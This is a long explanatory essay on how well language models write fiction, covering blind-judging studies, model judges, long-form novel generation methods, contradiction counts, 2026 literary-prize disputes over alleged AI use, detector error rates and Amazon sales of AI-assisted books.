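Swapping the human and AI labels changed people's choices by about 14 percentage points and the models' by 34. The models' bias against writing labelled as AI persisted when the label credited an "award-winning AI". Haverals and Martin suggest that the models learned a human prejudice in training.

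The essayists who praised or criticized Altman's story about grief all knew that a model had written it, so their opinions of the prose may partly reflect their opinions of the model.

Readers in a blind test may still guess which texts are by AI and judge them with prejudice. In *Art or Artifice?*, experts correctly attributed more than 80% of the stories by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to AI. If experts also recognized the prompted excerpts in the later experiment, prejudice may explain some of their dislike, and fine-tuning may have helped partly by making the models' writing harder to recognize. This is unlikely to be the main reason it helped. In the Queneau experiment, correct labels lowered GPT-4's results with human judges by only about 7 percentage points, whereas fine-tuning raised the AI's share of wins with experts by 45. However, the tasks differ, and trained writers may feel more strongly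 about machines than the public does.

### Newer models and model judges

Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, tested more recent models. They collected blind ratings of 100 stories that people had posted on Reddit and 100 by GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Mistral Large 3. Developers have since released stronger models than these. The researchers also had an open language model rate the same stories blind. These are some of the average ratings out of 5:

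| Quality | People: human stories | People: AI stories | Model judge: human stories | Model judge: AI stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |
| Originality | 3.13 | 3.18 | 4.68 | 5.00 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |
| Elaboration | 3.17 | 3.54 | 4.86 | 5.00 |
| Authenticity | 3.27 | 3.50 | 4.42 | 4.97 |

The human readers gave the two groups similar scores. Of the 11 qualities, only elaboration and authenticity showed a statistically significant difference, and the AI stories scored higher on both. These readers, who didn't know the source of each story, found the AI stories slightly more authentic, whereas readers in Raj's experiments marked AI texts down for seeming inauthentic.

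Matching amateurs on Reddit is much easier than writing great literature. The two groups of stories also came from different prompts, some of which may have been better than others.

The model judge was much less discriminating. It gave every AI story full marks on six of the 11 qualities. Its scores for the human stories varied more, but they correlated only weakly with people's ratings. The correlation for surprise was 0.01. The highest was 0.31, for elaboration, probably because it is easy to see that a story is long and detailed.

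Tutone and colleagues also checked whether surprisal correlates with quality. Readers found stories with less predictable words slightly less effective, with a correlation of −0.23, whereas Sui had found a very weak relationship in the other direction. Surprisal can help distinguish human prose from a model's, but on this evidence it is almost useless for identifying the better story.

They tested only one model judge, though earlier ones did no better. In *Art or Artifice?*, three models applied the 14 criteria, and their verdicts barely correlated with the experts'. This weakens other findings that depend on model judges, such as GPT-4.1 mini's strong preference for the stories Olmo wrote after post-training.

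A model can seem a better judge of poetry than it is if it has learned critics' opinions of the poems. The Common Reader's *Will AI have a taste all of its own?* describes testing a version of ChatGPT that someone had set up to assess poems. It gave Emily Dickinson 95 out of 100, A. E. Housman 89, and William McGonagall, famous for his terrible verse, 61. It then scored an AI imitation of *Paradise Lost* as highly as the Dickinson. The essay suggests that the program had learned the standard opinions of the well-known poems and couldn't judge unfamiliar ones. It also raises the possibility that AI is developing a taste of its own.

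Asking a model to explain its score may not help much. *What is Good?* (Moëll, 2026) studied how two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen QwQ, assessed writing that ranged from canonical literature to informal posts. Their explanations did not always match how they scored, and their scores depended more on a text's structure than on its word choice. A model that scores this way might miss the cleverness of the plain sentence in which Christie's narrator hides his crime.

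Leaving out the author's name may not make the test blind for a model. According to *Frontier models need only one text* (2026), leading models can now identify machine-written prose about as well as specialized detectors when asked. Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon named the right company for 98% of texts by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Nobody has yet shown how often a model judge recognizes machine-written prose unprompted, or whether it then scores the story higher or lower. The judge of the Reddit stories marked machine-written stories up, but the models in Haverals and Martin's study marked texts down when they were labelled as machine-written.

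## Writing at the length of a novel

The judges in Chakrabarty and Dhillon's experiment read passages of at most 450 words. A 90,000-word novel is 200 times as long, and it makes demands on a writer that readers can't assess from a single page.

A novel's facts have to agree, so a house with two staircases in chapter 3 can't have only one in chapter 20. Causes have to appear long before their effects, as with the narrator's secret in *The Murder of Roger Ackroyd*. Main characters usually change, and slowly enough for readers to believe it. Emma Woodhouse needs most of Jane Austen's *Emma* to find out how wrong she has been about other people and herself. Themes have to build, as in *The Great Gatsby*, where the green light means more at the end than when Gatsby first reaches towards it. The author also has to control the pace and keep the voice fresh for about six hours of reading.

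*A long-novel coordinate system, used in reverse*, an essay by an engineering student who drafted it with AI, argues that a long novel has to move through phases and that its central problem has to change along the way, perhaps from a private quarrel into a public one. In the author's experience, long machine-written fiction tends to repeat the same problem with small variations and to give away secrets too early. This is one reader's opinion, but it suggests faults to look for.

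Suppose that in chapter 2 of a 40-chapter detective novel, Edwin, who tells everyone he is colour-blind, is at a crowded party and passes his niece the red wool from a basket of red and green. In chapter 30, the detective remembers this and realizes that Edwin could tell the red poison bottle from the green medicine bottle after all. For the clue to work, the writer has to mention the wool in chapter 2 without drawing attention to it, avoid spoiling the clue in the next 27 chapters, and refer back to it accurately in chapter 30.

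### Having the text and using it

A model's context window is the amount of text it can process at once. In 2024, Gemini 1.5 Flash had a window of up to a million tokens, enough for about ten short novels. A model writing chapter 30 can therefore have all of chapter 2 in its context, but the wool mentioned there may still have no effect on what it writes.

In *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking*, Wan and Chen (2026) measured how well models use a long text by planting pairs of contradictory statements in machine-written stories and having a model look for them. In an early trial, the model found 93% of the contradictions in stories of 10,000 to 20,000 words, but only 53% in stories of 50,000 to 100,000 words. A stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, later found all 120 contradictions in a similar test, even when the two statements were about 100,000 words apart.

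The better model used its context well, but the planted statements were conspicuous, and the model had instructions to look for contradictions. A model writing chapter 30 has to use a passing remark about wool without anyone pointing it out.

### Outlines and teams of agents

The plans that researchers have found inside models usually reach only a few words ahead, so systems for long fiction write their plans down. The simplest method is to write an outline and then expand it chapter by chapter, with the outline in every prompt. If the outline mentions an object in both chapter 2 and chapter 30, the object will probably appear in both chapters of the book.

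But as Wan and Chen point out, an outline can't contain details the model invents later. The basket that is under the piano in chapter 2 may be on the window seat in chapter 30. If the model added the wool only while writing the party, the outline won't mention it.

*Agents' Room* (Huot, Amplayo and colleagues, 2024) divided the work of writing a story among nine agents, all based on Gemini 1.5 Flash. Four planned the central conflict, characters, setting and plot. The other five each wrote one part of the story, from the opening to the resolution. Every agent could read a shared document containing the plans and the parts already written.

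Writers and people with degrees in subjects such as literature made 9,900 pairwise ratings comparing the teams' stories with stories the same model wrote from a single prompt and with human stories from writing workshops. They preferred the stories by the teams with specialized writing agents to the single-prompt stories, but liked the human stories best.

The full team's stories averaged about 3,000 words, compared with 1,200 for a single prompt and 1,400 for the human writers. They were also more repetitive, scoring 45 on a measure of repeated three-word phrases within a story, against 29 for the single-prompt stories and 16 for the human ones. Some of this difference is due to length, since longer texts repeat more phrases. A writer of a 3,000-word story would need to return to Edwin's clue only a few pages after it appeared, which is much easier than doing so across a novel.

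*Agents' Room* had no agent to criticize the drafts. *Fabula* (Mirowski, Wedin and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind app that includes one. The app divides a script into scenes, and each scene into "beats" of up to about ten lines. It plans what the audience will learn and feel in each beat, and what each important character wants in a scene. Its more advanced versions generate several candidates for a plan or passage. A model acting as an editor lists the strengths and weaknesses of each, and the app keeps the best one.

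The researchers consulted 42 experts, mostly from theatre, television and universities. Several praised the system's structure, and one called it "terrific" at turning an idea into a workable scene. They were less impressed by the writing, which some described as "generic", "corny" and "creative 101". Writers could not get it to imitate Bertolt Brecht or Harold Pinter. One who tried Samuel Beckett had some success, but found it hard to stop the script from explaining everything. Another said the system "doesn't understand at all what irony or satire is".

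Most of these experts work with scripts, and Fabula was then running on Gemini 2.5 Flash, which Google has since replaced with better models. But some of their complaints were about the developers' idea of quality. The developers had improved Fabula with an automatic judge that applied 63 guidelines, drawn partly from writing manuals, and rewarded stories without inconsistencies. Two of the experts wanted more absurdity or non sequiturs. Mirowski and colleagues acknowledge that their judge might filter out oddities that experienced writers would build on.

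### Training a model to write more

Another approach is to train a model to write at greater length in one go. Wu, Bai and colleagues (2025) did this with reinforcement learning in *LongWriter-Zero*. They first trained a base model with 32 billion weights on another 30 billion tokens, mostly from books, reports and academic papers. They then had it respond to real users' requests.

Each response received three scores. The first was for length. If a request called for 2,700 to 3,300 words, a response in that range got full marks and one of 1,350 words got half. The second came from a reward model for writing quality. The third was for format and penalized repetition, because a model can reach a target length by repeating nearly the same paragraph.

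Planning made a large difference. On 100 writing requests judged by another model, a version that thought before writing had an Elo rating of 1,221, while a version that started writing immediately had 668. Elo ratings are also used in chess, where a player with a lead that large would win nearly every game. Neither version had the extra training on books and reports, which raised the rating to 1,447.

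The finished model also scored 8.69 out of 10 on WritingBench, a general writing test graded by a model, just ahead of the next best at 8.68. Its weakest area was literature and art, at 8.4. Three people with undergraduate degrees tended to prefer its responses to those of two strong rivals, but the comparison covered all sorts of requests, not only requests for fiction.

Training capped each response at 14,000 tokens, about a seventh of a short novel. A model like this could plan Edwin's clue in its notes, but it would reach the limit long before chapter 30. None of the three scores specifically rewards resolving a clue later in the story.

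### Learning to plan from real chapters

A finished novel contains the results of its author's decisions, but little of the reasoning behind them. In *Learning to Reason for Long-Form Story Generation*, Gurung and Lapata (2025) trained a model to supply some of that reasoning by rewarding it for plans that made the author's real next chapter easier to predict.

The model first reads a sketch of the whole book, a summary of the story so far, notes on three main characters, the previous chapter and a short synopsis of the next one. It then reasons about this material and writes a detailed plan for the next chapter. A frozen copy of the original model calculates how predictable the author's actual chapter is, once with the plan in its context and once without it. The measure is perplexity, which is 2 raised to the power of the average surprisal in bits:

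improvement = (1 − perplexity with the plan ÷ perplexity without it) × 100%

The reward is 0 for an improvement in perplexity below 0.05%, 0.5 for one between 0.05% and 1%, 0.9 for one between 1% and 2%, and 1 for anything higher. These percentages are small, but they compound across tokens. A plan that lowers the perplexity of a 2,000-token chapter by 2% makes the whole chapter more than 10¹⁷ times as likely.

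As on the star-shaped maps, the earlier words in the text make much of the rest easy to predict. A plan is therefore rewarded most where the chapter takes a turn that its opening doesn't reveal. Next-token prediction teaches a model to plan here, although it taught models to skip planning on the maps.

Gurung and Lapata used 30 books published in or after 2024, so that the models were unlikely to have seen them. They trained on 22 of these books. Their main model was small, with 7 billion weights. Before training, its plans made the real chapters very slightly harder to predict on average.

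People who worked in creative writing then compared chapters of about 1,500 words based on four books that the model had not trained on. These are the estimated chances that they would prefer a chapter from the trained planner:

| Compared with | Overall preference | Creativity | Plot |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same model without a plan | 76.5% | 81.2% | 52.9% |
| The same model with an untrained plan | 64.7% | 70.6% | 62.5% |
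| A model fine-tuned directly on the chapters | 90.0% | 84.2% | 89.5% |

The fine-tuned model did badly partly because it repeated itself and had only about 1,000 chapters to learn from. Each comparison used only 20 judgements, so the smaller advantages could be due to chance. In early tests, the judges almost always preferred the author's real chapter to any model's, so the researchers dropped the real chapters from the comparison.

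*Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks* (2025), which reuses the task, describes the reward as a proxy. Plans are rewarded for helping to predict what an author wrote, and this reward correlated only moderately (0.33) with the judges' preferences.

The method could teach a model to plant clues, since a plan that mentioned the wool would make the author's party scene more predictable. But the researchers left out each book's opening and closing chapters, where novelists often plant and resolve clues. By chapter 30 the model would have only a summary of chapter 2, which might omit the wool. The model also had a synopsis of each chapter, based on the real book, so the author had still made the most important plot decisions.

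### Keeping track of 100,000 words

Wan and Chen built a system that does write stories as long as a novel. A model writes an outline and then the chapters, one at a time. After each chapter it updates three lists, which record the characters' current situations, important past events, and anything the story still has to resolve. When it writes the next chapter, its context contains these lists instead of the earlier text, but it can search or reread earlier chapters and correct mistakes in them.

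They compared this with a system that used the same outlines but rewrote a summary of the story after every chapter. Both systems wrote from 100 prompts at lengths of up to 50,000 words, and from 50 prompts at 100,000 words. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was the only judge. It looked for places in roughly the last 10,000 words that contradicted anything earlier. These are the contradictions it reported per 10,000 words:

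| Length in words | GPT-5.6 Luna, summary | GPT-5.6 Luna, lists | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, summary | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 6.7 | 6.8 | 9.2 | 6.4 |
| 20,000 | 9.0 | 7.7 | 10.9 | 8.4 |
| 50,000 | 9.1 | 7.7 | 11.5 | 8.9 |
| 100,000 | 9.4 | 7.2 | 11.8 | 7.2 |

With the lists, the ends of the 100,000-word stories contained slightly fewer contradictions than the ends of the 20,000-word ones. If errors compounded as LeCun's formula suggests, the longest stories would have been by far the worst. A 100,000-word story cost about $1.32 to generate with the DeepSeek model.

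One pair of stories shows how a summary can change a fact. The plot concerns a videotape that affects only people born after 1990, so birth dates matter. In the version with summaries, Dr Vale says in chapter 13 that she was born in 1961. A later summary gives the year as "approximately 1963", and by chapter 38 her birth date is 6 February 1963. The lists kept such dates stable, but they can also preserve mistakes. In another story, a bishop called Armitage became Haldane a few chapters later and kept the new name.

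In principle, these lists are the best of the methods for Edwin's clue. After the party, the model can note that the story still has to explain how he recognized the red wool. The note remains until a later chapter resolves it, and in chapter 30 the model can search for the original sentence. But the model first has to recognize the wool as a clue, and it may not act on the note. In the 100,000-word stories by GPT-5.6 Luna, the judge found roughly two abandoned plot threads per story, and the lists made almost no difference. They helped DeepSeek-V4-Flash a little more, reducing the number from about 1.2 to 0.9.

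### How far to trust the counts

*Lost in Stories* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) counted contradictions in stories by a much wider range of models, written from 2,000 prompts asking for 8,000 to 10,000 words. With OpenAI's o4-mini as the judge, GPT-5 had 0.11 contradictions per 10,000 words and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 0.52. Yet in Wan and Chen's study, the newer GPT-5.6 Luna had about 8 when it wrote stories of similar length in one go. The newer model is very unlikely to be 70 times worse. The studies used different judges and counting methods, so their numbers are useful only for comparing models within the same study.

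Both judges make mistakes. DeepSeek-V4-Pro reported a contradiction of the expected type in a quarter of the control pairs, where the two statements agreed, and it often counted one contradiction several times. The *Lost in Stories* checker instead misses errors, and found only 55% of the 1,000 that the researchers had planted in a set of test stories. Two professional web novelists found 17%, but they read 200 stories in two days, for a dollar a story, so they can't have read very carefully. Their result is therefore weak evidence that readers overlook most contradictions.

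Most of the errors were about facts, such as names and numbers, or about the order of events. Contradictions about geography appeared, on average, 31% of the story's length after the original fact. In the two small models tested, next-word predictions were less certain in passages containing errors than in the text as a whole. A writing system could use that uncertainty as a signal to stop and check the earlier chapters.

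Neither study reports a rate of contradictions for published human novels. A low rate shows competence, but a great novel may have a few contradictions. In Defoe's *Robinson Crusoe*, Crusoe takes off his clothes to swim out to the wreck and then fills his pockets with biscuit, and the novel is still read three centuries later.

An apparent contradiction may also be deliberate. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't tell an error from a surprise the author is preparing. Edwin is colour-blind, so his choice of the red wool looks like the author's mistake until chapter 30. A system that corrected it would make the book more consistent but remove the clue.

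The scores for writing quality are even less helpful, because they are so close to the maximum that the test could hardly separate a competent novel from a great one. In Wan and Chen's tests at 20,000 words and above, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave both systems average scores between 8.9 and 9.3 out of 10 on WritingBench, whichever model wrote the stories. GPT-5.6 Luna's 10,000-word stories scored 9.2 even when it wrote them in one go.

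### Reading the whole book

People who work with manuscripts are less generous. According to Bransford, writers now ask freelance editors to "humanize" novels that AI wrote. Some people suggest that writers draft the important scenes and let AI fill the gaps, but he says a good novel has no gaps to fill. His example is the description of an abandoned mall in Gillian Flynn's *Gone Girl*, which ties the plot to the aftermath of the Great Recession. This is a serious objection to any system that expands an outline, because an outline is unlikely to specify what a detail like the mall should mean.

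Bransford also argues that AI can imitate a voice but can't create one. To show that it can't even imitate his, he asked Claude Opus 5.5 for the opening of a children's novel in his style. It began, "I sold my school to the most evil bank in America on a Tuesday." The joke is fine, but it could open many comic children's books. His own novel *Jacob Wonderbar and the Cosmic Space Kapow* opens with a boy's classification of substitute teachers, the older ones with "ancient metal thermoses". However, he used one short prompt, without examples of his writing or fine-tuning on his books, and he knew which text Claude had written.

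In 2023 the novelist Stephen Marche published *Death of an Author*, a short mystery written mostly by three AI programs. Dwight Garner, who knew how Marche had made the book, reviewed it in *The New York Times* and considered it arguably the first AI-written novel to be even halfway readable. Marche had guided the programs closely, so the book doesn't show what they could have done alone, and today's models are far more capable.

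There is very little evidence from blind judging about anything as long as a novel. The human judges in these studies read single pages, chapters or short stories, and only a model judged Wan and Chen's longest texts. People already buy novels produced with AI, such as Coral Hart's romances, but sales don't show how readers would rate the books blind.

A proper test would be expensive but feasible. If ten experienced readers each read the same 20 novels, at about six hours a book, they would spend about 1,200 hours in total. Published novels have already been selected by agents and editors, so a fair test would compare them with machine-written novels that an editor had also chosen from a large number.

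## Literary prizes, publishers and book sales

Prize juries read whole stories and novels and argue about which is best, and few experiments have asked readers to do the same. If a model were known for certain to have written a prize-winner, that would be good evidence that models can write well at full length. In 2026, writers honoured by three well-known prizes were accused of using AI, but none of these cases provides that evidence.

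### The Commonwealth Short Story Prize

The Commonwealth Short Story Prize names a winner from each of five regions and then an overall winner. In 2026 it drew more than 7,800 entries. The Caribbean winner was "The Serpent in the Grove" by the Trinidadian writer Jamir Nazir. The story is about a man who desires another woman and tries but fails to kill his wife. The magazine *Granta*, which had published the regional winners since the prize began in 2012, published the story on May 12 with the other regional winners.

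Readers soon accused Nazir of using AI. Dancey-Downs quotes one of the story's confusing lines, "She had the kind of walking that made benches become men". Models often write odd images like this, but so do people. *Write Me a Commonwealth Story* (Kejera, 2026) describes a test of every winning story since 2012 with the AI detector Pangram, which flagged Nazir's story and stories by two other writers as at least partly AI-generated. Kejera thinks Nazir's public praise of language models also made the suspicion plausible, though many people praise these models without using them to write fiction.

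The Commonwealth Foundation, which runs the prize, spent a month investigating. Its director-general, Farook, explains in *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize Update* (2026) that it did not use AI detectors, partly because of concerns about consent and the ownership of unpublished work, and partly because a detector's result is not conclusive on its own. Instead, the Foundation asked all the regional winners how they wrote, and it examined their drafts, notes and time-stamped documents. It was satisfied that none of them had used AI to write the winning stories. On June 30 it named Nazir the overall winner (Scroll.in, *Jamir Nazir wins 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize*, 2026). *Granta* decided to stop entering publishing partnerships over which it has no editorial control.

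At least seven people had read each winning story, and the judges stood by their choice. The case therefore suggests that a person can write a story that experienced judges admire and many other readers think a machine wrote, but it isn't evidence of how well models write.

Some critics said the story had won only because such prizes reward a postcolonial formula that a bot could follow. Kejera, whose own story was on the 2020 shortlist, tested this by rereading every winner and concluded that they are hardly formulaic. Most do have little plot and reach their main point within two paragraphs, perhaps because the first readers have to get through hundreds of entries quickly. But one runs backwards from a labourer's suicide, and another is about a bird who takes the form of a woman.

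### The Caine Prize

In October, Simbarashe Steyn Kundizeza of Zimbabwe won the Caine Prize for African Writing with "The Blue Fighter". Days later, *The Atlantic* published an article suggesting that AI wrote the story, because the AI detector Pangram had flagged almost all of it. Kundizeza denies using AI in his writing.

NPR's *A Zimbabwean writer won a prestigious literary award* (2026) describes the month-long investigation that followed. The investigators interviewed the people involved, compared drafts and checked the documents' timestamps. They established that Kundizeza had worked on the story for 27 hours in total, and he kept the award. He told NPR that, for some people, a shadow will always remain over his work.

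*The Atlantic* defended its article on the grounds that Pangram had rated all 25 previous winning stories as entirely human. This was useful evidence that the software doesn't routinely flag the kind of fiction that wins the prize. But it can't rule out a mistake about the twenty-sixth story, and the investigators had direct evidence of how Kundizeza wrote it.

### The Goncourt long list

The third dispute is less settled. In September, the organizers of the Prix Goncourt, France's most prestigious literary award, removed *C'était ça ou mourir* ("It Was That or Die") from their long list after investigating claims of AI use. Its author, the Haitian-Canadian writer Thélyson Orélien, says he used AI for research but not for writing.

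Orélien's Quebec publisher, Boréal, changed its position within a week. On October 14, *Utilisation de l'IA* (Fragasso-Marquis, 2026) reported that Boréal had no proof of AI use but condemned his admitted plagiarism in earlier work. Three days later, Orélien gave up trying to document the novel's origins, according to *Allégations d'IA* (Glorieux, 2026). This doesn't prove that he used AI, because a writer may have kept few drafts.

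On October 21, Boréal announced that new evidence indicated the use of AI "in the writing process", contrary to Thélyson Orélien's repeated assurances. It ended its relationship with him and said it would not reprint the book, according to La Télé's *Thélyson Orélien a utilisé l’IA dans son roman, selon son éditeur* (2026). Fabris's *Thélyson Orélien a utilisé l'IA pour écrire son roman* (2026) reports that the evidence was traces in the metadata of the novel's files. The next day, Orélien still insisted that he had written the book, in RTL's *Le livre a été écrit par moi* (2026). The German publisher Rowohlt later cancelled its edition, planned for spring 2027, citing undisclosed use of generative AI, according to Entangled Text's *Rowohlt drops Orélien's novel* (2026).

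The novel had won another award, the Prix du roman Fnac, so judges had admired it. But even if Boréal is right, it didn't specify in its announcement how much of the text came from a model. "The writing process" could mean anything from correcting a finished chapter's grammar to drafting the chapter from nothing. Without that information, nobody can credit a model with the passages the judges liked.

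### What a detector score can show

Pangram is one of the most accurate detectors of AI-written text. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites an evaluation by Pangram's developers, which found that the detector wrongly flagged 0.04% of human texts and missed 0.14% of machine-written ones.

Suppose a prize receives 10,000 stories and a model wrote ten of them. At those rates, Pangram would flag all ten and about four stories by people, so more than a quarter of the flagged writers would be innocent. If a model wrote 1,000 of the stories, Pangram would still wrongly flag about four human stories, but these would be fewer than one in 200 of those flagged. The reliability of a flag therefore depends on how many entrants use AI, which nobody knows. In either case, about four innocent writers would face an accusation. A low average error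 rate would not help them, so they would need evidence about their own stories, such as drafts. A cheat could forge drafts, but neither the Commonwealth Foundation nor the Caine Prize reported any sign that entrants had done so.

The error rates are also averages over 15 kinds of text, and they may be higher for a particular kind of literary prose. Misses can be far more common than 0.14%, as they were with the models fine-tuned on famous authors, so a clean result doesn't prove that a person wrote a text.

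According to NPR, all the authors accused in these prize disputes were nonwhite. Ellah Wakatama, who chairs the Caine Prize, calls the pattern part of a long history of racism in publishing. Bias could come from the choice of texts to check or from the software. *The Atlantic* compared Kundizeza's story with all the earlier Caine winners, but the choice of which prizes to examine could still be biased.

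The evidence on AI detectors is mixed. A 2023 study by a Stanford researcher found that many regularly mistook non-native English writing for AI. The detector Pangram was not yet available, and NPR reports that most later studies of it have found no such errors. Those studies can't settle a dispute about one story, and many writers in Africa and the Caribbean are native English speakers anyway. The Authors Guild, an American writers' organization, warns against accusing anyone on the basis of a detector alone.

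Kejera found another kind of bias in the evidence against the Caine winner. Part of that evidence was that the writing contained stereotypes about African life that are common among outsiders. Human writers used stereotypes long before computers existed, so if readers treat every cliché as a sign of AI, they will wrongly accuse many people whose only fault is an ordinary weakness in their writing.

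### Readers who can't tell

These disputes would be weak evidence about quality even if a jury had unknowingly given a prize to a machine-written story, because nobody would know how many other such stories had entered and lost, or how much a person had rewritten the winner. One success among thousands of failures would show that a model can occasionally produce a prize-winning story, but we would need a controlled comparison to measure how often.

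The disputes over prize stories suggest that readers have become unsure whether a person or a chatbot wrote what they are reading. Some judges and critics found a distinctive voice in the same stories that others thought sounded like a chatbot. Writers outside the prizes face the same doubt. The novelist Kathryn O'Connor Mertens has denied using AI to write *Wild Horse Country* and says she has drafts, handwritten notes and research to prove it, according to The Bookseller's *Author denies allegations she used AI to write book*. Rene Denfeld, another novelist whose work software has flagged, suggests in The Week's *When bots write books* that this happens because AI companies train their models on stolen books. Her explanation is unproven, but a model trained on a writer's books might well write somewhat like her.

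The suspicion has some basis. The Decoder's *human writers face an impossible race against chatbots* describes a survey of more than 1,200 authors by the book-marketing company BookBub, in which about a third used generative AI for plotting, outlining or writing, and most of them did not tell their readers. In March, Britain's Society of Authors introduced a "Human Authored" logo, but it relies on writers' own declarations, which readers had come to doubt.

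### Coral Hart's 371 books

Some writers acknowledge using AI. In *Quand un écrivain admet utiliser l’IA, en toute transparence*, Fortin-Gauthier, Volpato and Théroux (2026) interviewed the French author Sébastien Bailly, who is open about it. The most productive of these writers is a South African who uses the pseudonym Coral Hart. She told the news agency AFP, in an interview that appears in The Straits Times' *370 books in 20 months* (2026), that she had published 371 titles since February 2025, many of them romances. That is more than one every two days.

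Hart had worked in publishing for 14 years and written several dozen books without AI. She spent three months learning how different models behave and building a system around them. She says anyone who simply asks a chatbot for a book will get a "flaming dumpster fire of trash", because the model has nothing to work with.

She first chooses the concept, style, characters and chapter outlines. Her system then drafts the whole book in one sequence, though at first she needed two or three prompts for each paragraph. She considers ChatGPT good at dialogue but terrible at prose, Claude good at structure, and Grok useful for sex scenes. The first draft is generally not good, so she runs it through AI for structural edits. Another pass is used to find problems such as abandoned plot threads and characters whose eyes have changed colour. Finally, a human proofreader rewrites some of the text and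 removes any remaining signs of AI.

Hart estimates that she has sold more than a million books and earned more than $1 million in 2026. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite an earlier report that she sold roughly 50,000 copies across more than 200 novels in a single year. Sales may have risen sharply since then, or the larger figure may include audiobooks and the books she wrote without AI. One of her novels reached Amazon's top 100, but she uses market research to aim most of them at particular groups of readers.

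Hart answers critics by saying that her books sell and that readers return bad books. This is reasonable evidence that many customers get what they wanted. A romance reader may want a particular kind of couple, obstacle and happy ending, and a competent book can supply all three without an original sentence. The Decoder reports that models are still weak at emotional depth and the slow build-up of tension, which romance readers value most. Hart also decides what happens in each book and pays someone to fix the prose, so her sales don't show what a model could do alone.

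She generally doesn't disclose her use of AI unless a sales platform requires it. She asks of people who praised Orélien's novel until the accusations appeared, "do you hate it, or do you hate AI?" The experiments with AI labels support her suspicion that such readers object to AI rather than to the book, but their prejudice isn't evidence that the book is great.

### A prize for writing with AI

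The Prix Pascal, a new French award for works written with AI, requires entrants to disclose their use of AI. Three entrepreneurs created it after the Académie Goncourt rejected their proposal for a Goncourt for AI. The academy's president, Philippe Claudel, wants to change the Goncourt's rules to exclude the use of AI, according to Internazionale's *La letteratura ai tempi dell’ia* (2026).

Entrants had until the end of November to submit an unpublished text in French and a description of the tools they had used. Dancey-Downs reports that they also had to supply their prompts. On their website, Prix Pascal (2026), the organizers give a length of 300,000 characters, roughly 50,000 words, and promise the winner money and help with publication. As of December 5, they had apparently not announced a winner.

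The prompts could make the winning entry more informative than any of the disputed works, because readers could see who invented the plot and how many drafts the author rejected. But the prize doesn't test whether AI can write great fiction. Every entrant uses AI, so the winner won't have beaten any books that people wrote alone. The organizers write in the Prix Pascal manifesto that a machine's ability to write a text "proves nothing", and that the winning work must be useful, sound a warning or help to solve one of humanity's ecological, social or ethical problems. Jacques Attali, who chairs the jury, agreed to serve on condition that the prize did not go to a novel.

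### Sales on Amazon

Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues provide much broader evidence about the market. They took a random sample of self-published genre fiction released on Amazon between January 2023 and March 2026, balanced by genre and release date, and excluded titles with almost no sales activity. They obtained the full texts of 14,419 ebooks and matched them to daily sales records from a large publisher. None of the books included a disclosure of AI use.

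Pangram divided each chapter into short passages and labelled each one. A book's score was the percentage of its passages that Pangram did not label as human-written. The table covers pre-orders and the first 90 days on sale:

| Passages flagged | Share of books | Share of copies sold | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 71.7% | 72.5% |
| Up to 25% | 17.1% | 16.2% | 16.2% |
| More than 25% | 20.0% | 12.1% | 11.3% |

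The books in the bottom row earned about half as much on average as those with no flagged passages. The choice of 25% as the dividing line makes little difference. Books with more than half their passages flagged made up 15% of the sample and earned 7.1% of the revenue.

Because the books carried no AI labels, open prejudice against AI probably doesn't explain much of this gap. But sales also depend on more than the prose. Buyers see the cover, the price and the author's name, and an established novelist has followers that a new pen name lacks. Someone who releases a book every few days may also spend little on promoting each one.

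Among books with more than 25% of their passages flagged, the most successful sold 80,431 copies in a year and earned $643,000 before Amazon took its share. By the spring of 2026, books in this group accounted for about 20% of sales in the sample, up from almost none in early 2023.

These figures depend on Pangram, and a person might have written a flagged passage that a model then edited. Estimates of how common such books are also vary. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), a study of suspicion in readers' reviews, cites an estimate that more than half of the books released in 2025 contained AI text, but warns that detectors' accuracy depends heavily on how the text was produced.

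Reimers and Waldfogel applied a detector to 1,000-word previews and found that flagged books received lower ratings and sold less. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite this study but did not collect readers' ratings themselves. Ratings are closer to a judgement of quality than sales are, although romance buyers and literary prize judges may use very different standards.

The growing number of new books may also affect writers who don't use AI. Between 2023 and 2025, early revenue per book fell in seven of the eight genres even among books with no flagged passages. The exception was fantasy and horror, where AI text appeared latest and was least common. This is only a correlation, but it is consistent with a report in The Week that sales for Jess Michaels, a romance novelist with 117 books, have fallen so far that she is considering giving up publishing.

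One part of the study compares popular books with prize-winning ones. The researchers searched for phrases of at least five words that appeared in one to five other books but nowhere in a huge collection of web text. "The question circled his mind like a vulture" is one example. Such phrases made up 41.6% of the text in top-earning books with more than 25% of passages flagged, 37.2% in top-earning self-published books with no flagged passages, and 19.1% in 200 books that had won or been nominated for major literary awards.

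By this measure of phrase reuse, the human bestsellers were much closer to the AI-assisted ones than to the award-winning books. Genre and market demands may explain more of the difference in originality than AI use does. Reusing a phrase doesn't make a book bad, and the measure can't show that anyone copied a particular title.

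## Whether literature needs lived experience and an intention to communicate

A reader may like a language model's sentences and have no prejudice against machines, yet still object that the model has never lived and isn't trying to tell anyone anything. Coral Hart's question, "do you hate it, or do you hate AI?", leaves out this objection.

People who object in this way may mean that a writer without experience can't produce certain kinds of good sentence. They may instead mean that such a writer has nothing new to say, however good the sentences are. Or they may mean that literature is communication between people, so a text that nobody meant isn't literature at all. A reader can accept any one of these claims and reject the other two.

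### A plateful of blue water

In a passage that Read Max quotes, Sam Kriss argues that AI could never have written a line from Virginia Woolf's *To the Lighthouse*. When Mrs Ramsay comes out onto a quay and sees the bay, Woolf writes that "the great plateful of blue water was before her". Kriss says that a model has only statistical correlations between words. No AI has stood in front of a huge windswept view or sat down hungrily to a heap of food, he argues, so none can understand "the small, strange way" in which the two experiences are the same.

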